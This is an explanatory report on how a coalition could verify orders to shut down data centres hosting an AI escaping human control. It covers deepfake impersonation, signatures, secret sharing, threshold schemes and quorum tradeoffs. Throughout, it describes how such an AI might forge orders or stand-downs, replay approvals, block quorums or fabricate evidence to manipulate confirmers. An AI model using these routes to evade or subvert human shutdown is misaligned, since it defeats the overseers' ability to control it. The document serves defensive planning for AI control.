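# Confirming a coalition's orders by quorum: resistance to forgery against speed

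## The problem of acting on an order that may be forged

A group whose members must act together in an emergency needs to tell its own instructions from an enemy's. Armies and banks have long dealt with part of this problem by requiring more than one person to approve anything drastic, as in the two-person rule of nuclear command. The problem is harder for people planning how to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) that is escaping human control, because the AI may be able to impersonate any member of the group in writing, speech or video, and it may act faster than people can check with one another.

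A coalition here is a group of people or organisations that have agreed to act together against such an AI. An order is a message telling coalition members to take a specific, high-consequence action. A forged (or spoofed) order appears to come from the coalition, but the adversary made or altered it.

There is no public record of any such coalition, but at least one planning study for loss of control proposes actions it might take. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres and power supply among the things a runaway AI would depend on, and proposes shutting them down in stages as an incident gets worse. Gruetzemacher requires "extremely high-confidence verification" for the most drastic stage, but acknowledges in a footnote that it may not be possible to reach such confidence quickly.

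### Seven confirmers and one order

Suppose a coalition has picked seven confirmers, whose approval counts towards carrying out an order. They live in different cities and have ordinary jobs. The order is to cut power to a group of data centres where the coalition believes the AI is running. Operators at the sites, who also belong to the coalition, can open the breakers and stop the backup generators within minutes, and will do so once enough of the seven confirm.

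If the operators carry out a forged order to shut down machines, whatever else runs in the same buildings stops too, possibly including hospital records and payment systems. The coalition will then find it harder to get anyone to act next time. An AI might want this because the machines belong to a rival or to the people hunting it, or because it wants to see how the coalition reacts.

The other error is to carry out a genuine order too late or not at all. If the AI copies itself elsewhere while the confirmers are still phoning each other, cutting the power does the same damage but achieves little. Checks against forgery usually make this error more likely, because each one takes time and depends on somebody being awake and reachable.

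An adversary can cause the second error by forging a stand-down instead of an order to act. Suppose enough confirmers have approved a real order, and an operator at the breaker is about to carry it out. A caller whose voice the operator recognises then says there has been a mistake and everyone should stand down. Most people would comply because waiting feels cautious, but it is cautious only if the call is real. A stand-down therefore needs as much proof as the original order.

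A stand-down order was forged in March 2022, when a fabricated video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reports that hackers put the video on a news station's website and ran matching text across its live broadcast. The fake was poor, and viewers noticed the wrong accent. The government had been warning of such videos for weeks. Zelenskyy soon answered on his own Telegram channel, but a coalition might not have a trusted channel left on which to answer.

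The researchers quoted by Michigan Public also worried that some people would now suspect the next genuine broadcast of being fake. Even bad forgeries are therefore useful to the coalition's adversary, because operators who received twenty clumsy fake orders in a week would learn to ignore the twenty-first, which might be real.

### How well machines imitate people

Voices are already easy to copy. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with a commercial service and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) ran a larger test, with 1,290 listeners and 100 public figures, and found a rate of 59%. The rate for two genuine recordings of one person, taken from different interviews or podcasts, was only ten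 points higher, at 69%.

Listeners also reject real voices. In a second experiment by Barrington and colleagues, people judged whether single clips were real or generated, and mistook about a third of the real voices for generated ones. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts of scam calls and found average accuracy below chance. Its participants relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional tone, which current speech software can reproduce. An operator who has learnt to be suspicious will therefore hang up on some real confirmers. Most listeners in the two larger studies did not know the speakers, and the clips were short. Confirmers who have worked together for years would probably do better, but it would be rash to rely on that as a defence.

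Forging live video takes little more effort. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, note that one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough to wear someone else's face in a call. They recorded 108 sessions with six volunteers, using a swapped face in two thirds of the sessions, while software prompted random gestures such as turning the head or covering an eye. Their error rates imply that the check accepted two of the 72 impostor sessions and rejected four of the 36 honest ones. The random gestures helped overall, but covering the face with a hand made one of the two face-swap tools harder to catch than sitting still did, probably because that tool has a setting for hands. The study is small, and its main lesson is that a check that works now may stop working within a year.

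Imitating someone's writing seems to be harder, at least when software judges the result. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models to copy the style of Amazon reviewers from samples. Most didn't get close, and the best one had copied whole phrases from the samples. But the prompts were simple, and the models date from January 2026 or earlier. Gupta and Ishihara also cite work in which human readers failed to spot such imitations. An order as short as "cut the power now, all sites" also has hardly any style to check.

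Seven people confirming an order on one video call may amount to a single confirmation, or to none, because forgers can fake the whole group. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom meeting in which the victim saw Singapore's prime minister, its president, a cabinet minister and foreign dignitaries, all of them synthetic. The victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). The fraudsters had sent the invitation and set up the meeting, so the extra faces added no independent evidence.

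A recipient can defend against impersonation without spotting the fake, by asking for a piece of shared knowledge. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) treats recognising synthetic media and preventing deception as separate problems, and mentions an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that the recipient stopped this way. The method works well against a stranger but badly against an AI that has read both people's email, and the answer becomes less secret each time someone says it aloud.

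### Keys, signatures and hashes

Digital signatures avoid this weakness because the owner of the secret never has to reveal it. Each confirmer's device generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays inside the device and a public key that goes to everyone. To confirm an order, the device combines the order's text with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. The operator's computer then checks the signature against the text and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed that exact text, so even a perfect copy of the confirmer's voice would not help a forger pass it.

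In practice the device signs a hash of the order. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same string. Changing "three sites" to "four sites" gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash, so signing the hash is as good as signing the text. Comparing hashes is also a simple way to check whether the confirmers approved the same thing. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification for having several people approve an AI agent's action, requires every approval to carry the hash of that specific action, so an approval of anything else does not count.

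The assumption that nobody can forge a signature is still a good one, with a caveat from December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a joint statement by US security agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Separate guidance from the National Security Agency told operators of classified and military networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some common in signing software, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but they also advised moving quickly to newer algorithms.

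The newer algorithms are also open to doubt. Some of them are based on lattices, and days earlier the AI company Anthropic had published results that it said "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but have no practical consequences today. A coalition whose adversary is an AI has more reason than most to worry about unpublished discoveries. It could ask each confirmer to sign with two unrelated algorithms, which would add almost no delay.

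### Replay and enrolment

A signature stays valid even when the order it approved is no longer current. Suppose the coalition held a drill in March and the confirmers signed a real-looking order to cut the power. An adversary that kept a copy could send it again in June, which is called a replay, and every signature would pass. The usual remedy is to include a single-use number and an expiry time in the text the confirmers sign. The operators must then keep their own record of used numbers and their own reliable clock. Schrock points out that comparing the times in the approvals does not prevent backdating, since the signing side supplied those times.

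A more basic problem is that the calculation shows only that a signature matches a public key, not whose key it is. An adversary that slips its own public key into the list under a confirmer's name can then sign as that confirmer without forging anything in the mathematical sense. Enrolment ties keys to people, and it is safest done in person before any crisis. The seven meet the operators, prove their identities, and hand over their public keys for a list that the operators keep offline. Schrock requires the list of approvers and the rules to come from an authenticated source separate from the approvals, and rejects two approvals made with one key, in case somebody has enrolled a single device under two names.

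Lost devices are a difficult case. A confirmer who loses a phone needs a new key, but an AI that can imitate that person's voice and face can claim the same loss. If the coalition accepts replacement keys over a video call, its system is only as secure as that call. Requiring another meeting in person avoids this weakness but may leave the coalition one confirmer short when it needs to confirm an order.

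### Quorums and timelocks

Under a k-of-n quorum, an order is valid once any k of the n confirmers approve it, where k is the threshold. With a 4-of-7 quorum, the operators cut the power when they receive valid approvals of the same order from any four confirmers. One stolen key or one bribed confirmer is then not enough to trigger a shutdown. But an adversary can prevent a shutdown by keeping four of the seven asleep, offline or doubtful, because the other three cannot make up a quorum.

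The detailed rules shift the balance between the two errors. In Schrock's draft, anything missing, malformed or unrecognised counts as "not satisfied". This is sensible when an AI agent asks to move money, because a refusal usually does little harm, but for the coalition a refusal may be disastrous. By default, the draft also excludes from the quorum any approval dated more than 15 minutes after the first. This gives an attacker less time to compromise the remaining approvers once some have signed, but if the fourth confirmer wakes up after 20 minutes, the group has to start collecting approvals again.

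A timelock is a compulsory wait between approval and execution, during which someone can cancel the order. An hour's timelock would give the three confirmers who did not sign a chance to notice that something is wrong, but it would give the AI the same hour. Someone must also decide who may cancel. If any one confirmer can, a single stolen key can block every genuine order, but if cancelling takes four, an honest warning may arrive after the power is off.

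### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed a particular text. With careful enrolment, the operators also know whose key it is. They do not know whether its owner was holding the device, acted freely, or read and understood the order. Schrock acknowledges that passing all the checks in the draft does not establish comprehension or voluntary approval, and does not stop enough people from colluding. Someone who controls the software that collects approvals could show confirmers different descriptions of the same action and still obtain valid signatures. Adding signers may even make things worse if each assumes the others have read the order properly.

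Very fast approvals are a warning sign, and Schrock suggests recording how long each approver looked at the request before signing. These records mostly help afterwards, to work out which approvers hadn't read which requests.

A signature also does not show that an order is wise. This seems the most serious gap for the coalition, because an adversary that cannot forge signatures has a strong reason to manipulate the people who make them. It could fabricate evidence of an escape (server logs, a panicked call from an engineer, a news report) and lead seven honest confirmers to conclude that the power must go off. All seven signatures would be genuine, even though the adversary had brought about the order. The Singapore fraud worked this way, in that the fraudsters did not need to imitate the victim because they supplied a convincing reason to pay. Cryptography can force an adversary to persuade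 the confirmers, but the outcome then depends on how well they judge under pressure.

### Where the evidence comes from

The mathematics of signatures and quorums applies to a coalition exactly as it does to a bank, as long as its assumptions hold. Evidence on how people respond comes from experiments on judgement and urgency, whose participants usually have little at stake, and from case reports of false or mistaken orders in warfare, fraud and other emergencies. The closest cases in structure are thefts from accounts that need several signatures to move money, along with records of how quickly the signers reacted once an attack had begun. These involve real keys and an opponent in a hurry, but the opponents are thieves and a wrong approval loses money. Exercises and planning studies deal directly with a runaway AI, but the loss of control is hypothetical.

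None of this evidence comes from a real coalition of the kind described here. The largest difference is probably the adversary, which might contact all seven confirmers at once, impersonate a different person to each, and change its story after every refusal.

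## Secret sharing and threshold signatures: what the mathematics guarantees

An operator working under a 4-of-7 quorum has to check that four confirmers took part. The operator can count four separate signatures, or the coalition can split a single key among the seven confirmers so that any four can use it but no three can. Part of the mathematics behind splitting the key holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, which no ordinary signature can offer. Separate signatures are still better for a coalition in most cases, for reasons that are more practical than mathematical, such as confirmers being asleep when they are needed.

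### Splitting a secret into shares

Physical locks are poorly suited to enforcing a quorum. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook problem about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock, and no two groups can lack the same one, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. There are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. A 4-of-7 quorum would need 35 locks and 20 keys each.

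Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, k points determine a curve whose formula contains powers of x up to k − 1. A dealer (whoever sets up the scheme) makes the secret the height of the curve at x = 0 and picks the other coefficients at random. The dealer then gives each person the height at a different x as their secret share. Any k people can work out the curve from their shares and read off the secret.

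Suppose the secret is 7, there are five people, and the threshold is three. The dealer picks 3 and 5 at random, which gives f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². The arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after dividing by 17 is kept. For x = 2, the formula gives 7 + 6 + 20 = 33, which leaves 16. The shares for x = 1 to 5 are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11.

To recover the secret, the participants multiply their shares by certain weights and add the results. For persons 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so they get 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. The weights depend only on who takes part, so they can be public. Person i's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other participants j, which for person 1 is 2/1 × 3/2 = 3. Persons 2, 4 and 5 would use the weights 9, 12 and 14, calculated modulo 17, and get 466, which also leaves 7 when divided by 17.

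Now suppose an attacker steals the shares of persons 1 and 2. Since 3·15 − 3·16 = −3, the attacker knows that the secret is the third share minus 3. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret. If it were 3, the secret would be 0 and the curve 5x + 10x². If it were 11, the secret would be 8 and the curve 8 + 10x + 14x². Both curves pass through the two stolen points, and the dealer's random choice makes them as likely as the true one. A faster computer does not help, because even an attacker who lists all 17 possibilities has no reason to prefer any of them. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. Real systems replace 17 with a prime of about 76 digits, which makes guessing hopeless too.

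The guarantee fails if the dealer's software picks the coefficients predictably, because two shares may then be enough. It also does not cover dishonest participants. If person 3 hands in 11 instead of 10, the formula gives 8, and the others find out only when the key doesn't work.

With n = 2k − 1, as in 3-of-5 or 4-of-7, the group can lose k − 1 shares and still recover the secret, while an attacker who holds another k − 1 learns nothing about it. The dealer can make stolen shares useless without changing the secret by drawing a new random curve with the same height at x = 0. For example, the curve 7 + 2x + 9x² gives new shares of 1, 13, 9, 6 and 4. An attacker who stole 15 and 16 last year and steals person 3's new share today gets 3·15 − 3·16 + 9 = 6 instead of the secret, 7. Shamir recommends changing the curve frequently. This helps only if people delete their old shares, since any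 three old shares still give 7.

### Rebuilding the key on one machine

Shamir's example of approval by several people is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the company's key. The signing device rebuilds the key from any three cards, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir notes that the device contains no secret between uses, so it needs no protection against inspection.

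That is true if somebody only examines the device, but not if somebody has reprogrammed it. Malicious software has to keep only one copy of the key for the attacker to be able to sign anything alone from then on. Neither the threshold nor a later change of shares prevents this, because the key itself stays the same. A coalition that worked this way would assemble its key during a crisis, when the AI has the most reason to be watching that machine.

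A rebuilt key is also weak evidence that people agreed to anything. Schrock warns in the EP-QUORUM draft that combining shares proves only that enough shares came together, and forbids implementers from calling it human approval. Four confirmers might have typed in their shares after reading the order, or a thief might have found four backups.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

A threshold signature avoids the problem because the key never exists in one place during signing. It is a single digital signature that can be produced only if at least k holders of key shares take part. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method. It is RFC 9591, an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force, not a standard.

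FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are easier to understand first with one signer. They use a fixed point B on an elliptic curve and a rule for adding points. A computer can quickly calculate sB, the sum of s copies of B, even when s has 76 digits, but nobody has published a practical way to recover s from sB on an ordinary computer. The private key is s and the public key is sB. To sign an order, the signer's device picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = rB. It hashes R, the public key and the order together to get a number c, called the challenge. The signature consists of R and z = r + c·s. The operator's computer recomputes c and checks that zB = R + c(sB), which holds for a valid signature because both sides equal (r + cs)B.

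**Key generation.** The confirmers need Shamir shares of s. A trusted dealer can pick s, split it and hand out the shares, but must then delete everything. The dealer is again a single point of attack, though the coalition can choose when to generate the key and do it on an offline machine before any crisis. The alternative is distributed key generation. In the usual version, each confirmer picks a random number, splits it among all seven, and adds the shares it receives to the one it kept. The key is the sum of the seven random numbers, which nobody ever calculates.

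In the first round, each device picks two nonces, keeps them secret, and sends the corresponding points on the curve to a coordinator, a computer that passes messages between the confirmers. The devices don't need the order for this round, so they could complete it in advance.

In the second round, the coordinator chooses the participants and sends them the order with the full list of points from the first round. Each device hashes the order and the list to get a number that fixes how its two nonces combine into one. Changing the order or the list of participants changes the combination, so a dishonest coordinator can't mix answers that confirmers gave to different orders. Each device then computes the challenge c and returns its combined nonce plus c times its weight times its share.

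**Combining and verifying.** The coordinator adds up the answers, and the operator checks the total like any other Schnorr signature. The small example from before shows why this works. Take the shares 15, 16 and 10, a challenge of 4, and combined nonces of 6, 2 and 12. The three answers are:

- person 1: 6 + 4·3·15 = 186, which leaves 16
- person 2: 2 − 4·3·16 = −190, which leaves 14
- person 3: 12 + 4·10 = 52, which leaves 1

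They add up to 31, which leaves a remainder of 14. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 3 (the remainder of 6 + 2 + 12) would have got the same result, since 3 + 4·7 = 31. Adding the values performed the weighted sum that recovers the secret, but the nonces masked every term, so nobody saw the key.

If a device uses the same nonces for several orders, the other participants can solve for its share. Connolly and colleagues therefore require each device to delete its nonces after answering. Restoring a phone from a backup made between the two rounds could bring old nonces back.

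If the coalition generated and distributed its shares securely, an attacker who controls the coordinator and k − 1 confirmers cannot forge an order. Blocking an order is much easier, because a single wrong answer from a confirmer spoils the attempt, although the coordinator can identify that confirmer and leave them out of the next one. The coordinator can also block an order by doing nothing. Connolly and colleagues note that the coalition can remove the coordinator by having every device communicate with every other.

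### One signature or four

With the common Ed25519 curve, a FROST signature takes 64 bytes however many people signed, while four separate signatures take 256. The difference matters on a blockchain, where users pay for space, but is negligible for an operator's computer. Size could matter over a slow radio link, though at 1,200 bits a second, 256 bytes take under two seconds to send. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are far larger, at about 3.3 kilobytes each for a common version, so sending four at that speed would take about a minute and a half.

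A list of separate signatures is better for accountability because the order itself then identifies whose keys signed it. A FROST signature looks the same whichever four confirmers produced it, so after a forged order the coalition could not tell from the signature whose shares the attacker had used. The coordinator can check and record each person's answer, but the coalition would then have to trust the coordinator's records.

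In an emergency, the most important difference between the methods is how they handle people who do not respond. With separate signatures, confirmers sign whenever they see the request, and the order is valid as soon as any four have signed. In FROST the weights depend on who takes part, so the coordinator has to fix the group before the second round. If one of the chosen four then stops responding, the other three answers are useless and the coordinator must start again with another of the 35 possible groups of four. Connolly and colleagues mention a wrapper called ROAST that deals with unresponsive signers, but it is another protocol to build and test.

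Splitting a key does have one lasting advantage: the shares can change while the public key stays the same, so the operators have nothing to update. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, points out that a leaked signing key stays dangerous until everyone who relies on it has replaced the public key. Splitting would therefore suit a coalition whose operators are hard to reach, or whose equipment can store only one public key. For seven people and an order they may never have to give, a list's simplicity seems worth more.

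### What an approval has to cover

Whichever kind of signature the coalition uses, the approved text has to cover more than the action itself. The EP-QUORUM draft is a helpful checklist for this, but it is an individual draft from September 2026 that expires in March 2027, and no standards body has adopted it.

Each approval in the draft covers a hash of the rules in force as well as a hash of the exact action. Without the rules hash, an adversary who collected three genuine approvals under a 4-of-7 quorum could present them with an older policy that required only three.

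By default, the approvals must come from different people, none of whom initiated the action. If the confirmer who notices the escape also proposes the shutdown, the coalition needs approval from four of the other six, a stricter rule than its members may think they agreed to. Even if a policy allows one person to give several approvals, each must use a different key.

The draft's window, which a coalition could set longer than the default 900 seconds, limits only how far apart the approvals may be. If an adversary held back four approvals given within ten minutes of each other and delivered them a week later, they would still pass that check, so the order still needs its expiry time.

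Some of the draft's rules would work badly for a coalition. One invalid signature makes the whole quorum fail. The software that collects approvals is supposed to filter out invalid ones, but an adversary who could add one to the finished bundle would block a genuine order. Operators could safely ignore invalid approvals, since they would still need four valid ones. The draft also treats a refusal as the approver's signed and final decision, which the recipient may weigh as evidence against the action. That is useful if a confirmer has spotted a forgery, but the coalition would have to decide beforehand how much one refusal counts, because the adversary may have signed it with a stolen key.

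An optional ordered mode makes approvers sign in sequence. It accepts only the first k people on the list, so a 4-of-7 quorum would depend on four particular people, and one unavailable phone could block it. Earlier revisions also misstated what this mode proved, because each approval referred to the one before, but someone could prepare all the texts in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. In the current revision, each approver signs a hash of the previous approver's completed signature, which nobody can compute before that signature exists. Schrock says that no formal proof covers the new construction. Three programs agree on the test cases, but the same team wrote all three.

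Schrock's own list of what a quorum does not prevent is more useful than most of its rules. Besides collusion, the list includes coercing all the required people at once and one person enrolling under several identities with several devices, which would pass every check. In all these cases the quorum leaves signed evidence under named identities, which may deter an employee who fears prosecution but seems unlikely to deter an AI. Thieves have also emptied accounts protected by quorums without breaking any cryptography.

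### How long the computation takes

None of this takes a computer long, even with the slower methods that resist quantum computers. ML-DSA, the main signature standard of this kind, is awkward to split among several signers. Part of each signature must stay below a certain size to avoid leaking information about the key, so the signers discard most attempts and try again. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) describes a way to share the signing that still produces ordinary ML-DSA signatures. Between 21% and 45% of attempts succeed, about the same rate as with one signer.

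Kao gives times for three versions with a 3-of-5 threshold, including failed attempts. The first, which relies on a protected area of the coordinator's processor, takes 5.8 milliseconds. The second, which needs no trusted hardware, takes 21.5, and the third, designed for people who answer at different times, takes 22.1. With a 32-of-45 threshold, a single attempt takes less than 100 milliseconds in the first and third versions. The second takes about 130 to 194 milliseconds per attempt once the threshold reaches 16, so even at the lowest success rate it produces a valid signature in less than a second on average.

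Messages between distant cities could easily take longer than the arithmetic. If each of five rounds took a fifth of a second and the group needed four attempts, the messages would add four seconds. The version for people who answer at different times gives them a window of, for example, five minutes. The default window in EP-QUORUM is about 40,000 times as long as a 3-of-5 signature takes to compute. Faster cryptography would therefore barely speed up a coalition's confirmation, because the delay comes from finding people, waking them and giving them time to read.

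The limits of Kao's scheme matter more here than its speed. It currently needs a trusted dealer, and its security proofs assume that the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts. An AI would more likely choose during the protocol, after seeing who had answered. Kao describes security against such an attacker as an open problem for lattice schemes.

### Which guarantees survive new attacks

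Shamir's scheme needs no assumption about an attacker's computing power, but FROST loses that protection when it publishes a public key. An attacker who can compute the secret s from the public key sB does not need any shares. Large quantum computers could do this, and Connolly and colleagues state that FROST does not aim to resist them.

The danger may come before quantum computers do. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the US government will not say which systems are affected by the discoveries Matishak and Martin reported. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the discoveries affect anything using elliptic curves or the older RSA method. If that assumption is right, FROST is affected too. A coalition choosing a system today has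 little reason to rely on elliptic curves alone.

ML-DSA rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about finding particular points in these grids seem very hard. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that ML-DSA uses structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes the calculations more efficient. The best practical attacks had ignored this pattern. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack that exploits the pattern, found by unreleased versions of its AI, Claude.

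The attack needs a quantum computer, and its advantage appears only for very large lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly n to the power of log n, where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. This grows much more slowly than 2 to the power of n, the kind of growth designers want. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and adds blocks to make its stronger versions. The panel estimated that attacking the weakest version would take far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, which is much worse for the attacker than known methods that are already infeasible.

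NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to adopt them much faster. Ryan advised those who already use ML-DSA to do nothing yet, because rushing to change keys could cause worse mistakes.

These assessments are reassuring about the present, but CIRG expects the attack to improve, and nobody knows whether the improvements will reach the sizes in use. The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature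 that NIST was considering. CyberScoop reported that the attack halved the effective key strength, so keys would have to double in size. No production system used HAWK, but the case shows that AI can find weaknesses in a serious published design.

In its November results, Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its proofs strengthen the case for their security. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and making each scheme easy to replace. A coalition can do both with separate signatures, for example by pairing ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, a standard that depends only on hash functions. Doing the same with threshold signatures is much harder. Porechna cites a proof that no method that treats the hash function as a black box can split hash-based signatures among signers, and the remaining methods are too slow or need elaborate preparation.

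### Shares as a second check

Porechna's own design, from July 2026, uses ordinary signatures and adds a separate check based on Shamir's scheme. It is meant for companies that hold digital assets for their customers, but it could also guard a circuit breaker. The operators carry out an order only if at least k members have signed it and at least k have contributed to a "seal" made from shared secrets.

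During setup, the members jointly create many numbered slots, each good for one order. A slot contains two secret numbers, a and b, and every member receives a share of both. To approve an order, the members' devices hash it together with the slot number to get a number h, and the seal is a·h + b. No device holds a or b. Each device computes the same formula with its own shares, and the operators combine the results with the usual weights.

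Modulo 17, let a = 7, with the same shares as before, 15, 16 and 10, and let b = 4, with shares 12, 15 and 13. If the order gives h = 3, the first member computes 15·3 + 12 = 57 and sends the remainder, 6. The other two send 12 and 9. The operators compute 3·6 − 3·12 + 9 = −9, which equals 8 modulo 17. This matches 7·3 + 4 = 25, which also equals 8. Before combining the numbers, the operators check each member's shares against hashes recorded during setup, so a member who sends a wrong number cannot spoil the result unnoticed.

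An adversary who steals or mathematically breaks every signing key still cannot make the seal without the shares. The secrecy of a and b below the threshold does not depend on lattices or elliptic curves, and checking the shares requires only a sound hash function. If a signature scheme is broken, the members register new keys and keep their existing shares. Members can use different schemes, but an order is then only as secure as the weakest signature in its quorum.

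The second gate adds little if both secrets are stored on the same phone. Porechna notes that standard security modules protect only the signing key, so the shares have to be stored elsewhere. A coalition could keep them on a second device in a different place, but each confirmer would then have to find two devices, possibly in the middle of the night.

A coalition with several sites faces a subtler weakness. Members reveal their shares for an order's slot when they approve it, so that the operators can check the approvals. Anyone who sees k approvals can work out a and b, and could then make a valid seal for a different order in the same slot. An adversary that already held the signing keys and had broken into the computer at one data centre could use a genuine order there to forge another for a site that had not yet marked the slot as used. Porechna requires everyone who enforces orders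 to agree on which slots have been used, but sites that an AI has cut off from each other cannot do that. Giving each site its own slots, and encrypting each approval for that site alone, would prevent this forgery.

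## How the number of confirmations changes forgery risk and delay

Raising the threshold k gives more people a chance to notice a forged order, but it also requires waiting for more people before acting on a genuine one. Two formulas describe this tradeoff if the confirmers judge and reply independently. An adversary would try to undermine that independence, so the formulas are best read as describing a favorable case for the coalition.

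### The chance that a forgery passes

Suppose each of n confirmers wrongly approves a forged order with probability p, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that exactly four out of seven approve it is 35·p⁴·(1 − p)³. There are 35 ways to choose the four, each of whom errs with probability p, while each of the other three gets it right with probability 1 − p. With p = 0.1 this comes to 0.255%. A 4-of-7 quorum also fails if five, six or seven people approve, and adding those cases gives 0.273%. In general the risk is the binomial tail

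P(X ≥ k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j)·pʲ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where X is the number of confirmers who approve the forgery and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and drills would give a coalition only a rough estimate of its own p. Small errors in p change the risk a lot. If p is really 0.2, the risk at k = 4 is 3.3%, about twelve times as high. The formula also covers only a single attempt. With p = 0.1 and k = 4, an adversary that could try 100 times would have about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once, if the confirmers were equally alert each time.

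### The wait for k replies

For the delay, suppose reply times follow an exponential distribution with mean m. This means that someone who has been silent for an hour is as likely to reply in the next minute as someone who has just received the order. If seven people take 20 minutes each on average, the first reply arrives after an average of 20/7 minutes, because any of the seven can provide it. Six people then remain, so the second reply takes another 20/6 minutes, the third 20/5 and the fourth 20/4. The total is 15.2 minutes. The general formula is

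expected wait = m(H_n − H_(n−k)), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n.

This is a textbook result that engineers use for computers that share a calculation, as in *Rateless Codes for Near-Perfect Load Balancing in Distributed Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2018). The table applies both formulas to seven confirmers, with p = 0.1 and m = 20 minutes.

| Threshold k | Chance that a forgery passes | Average wait in minutes |
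|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 15% | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 10.2 |
| 4 | 0.27% | 15.2 |
| 5 | 0.018% | 21.9 |
| 6 | 0.00064% | 31.9 |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 51.9 |

Going from three confirmations to four adds five minutes and cuts the risk to about a tenth. The seventh confirmation adds 20 minutes because only one person is left who can give it. It reduces the risk from about one in 156,000 to one in ten million, but that reduction is worth little if p is a guess.

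Some genuine orders also take much longer than average to confirm. With a 4-of-7 quorum, about one in twenty takes more than half an hour. If all seven must confirm, one in twenty takes more than 98 minutes.

A coalition can reduce both forgery risk and delay by recruiting more confirmers. A 5-of-10 quorum has a forgery risk of 0.16% and an average wait of 12.9 minutes, both lower than for a 4-of-7 quorum, but the coalition must enrol and train three more people and keep them honest.

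### How well the waiting formula fits

The best test of the waiting formula comes from blockchains. He and Fujihara (2026), in *Diagnosing High-Performance BFT Consensus via Mixture Modeling of Block Time Distributions*, derived a version for networks whose computers agree on each new block of transactions once about two thirds have confirmed it. They compared it with millions of block times from two networks. It fitted the times from Hyperliquid well, which has 21 computers and recommends placing them near Tokyo. Describing Aptos, which has about 148 computers spread over several regions, took a mix of three or four speeds, and very long waits were more common there than the exponential model allows. Both networks finish in a fraction of a second, so only the general pattern could apply to people. Seven confirmers in different cities with ordinary jobs are probably more like Aptos.

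People's reply times are much more uneven. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) gives a median reply time of 47 minutes and a mean of 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours. An exponential distribution with the same median would have a mean of only 68 minutes. These were ordinary emails, and the figures leave out messages that nobody answered.

Such uneven reply times delay quorums with high thresholds far more than others. If people reply independently, the fourth of seven replies has an even chance of arriving within the median reply time, whatever the distribution. Seven people who answered like these email users would therefore reach a 4-of-7 quorum within 47 minutes half the time, even though the mean reply time is 19 hours. A 7-of-7 quorum must wait for the slowest person, so it has an even chance of being complete only by the time about 91% of individual replies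 would have arrived. This dependence on the slowest person seems a better argument against very high thresholds than the averages in the table.

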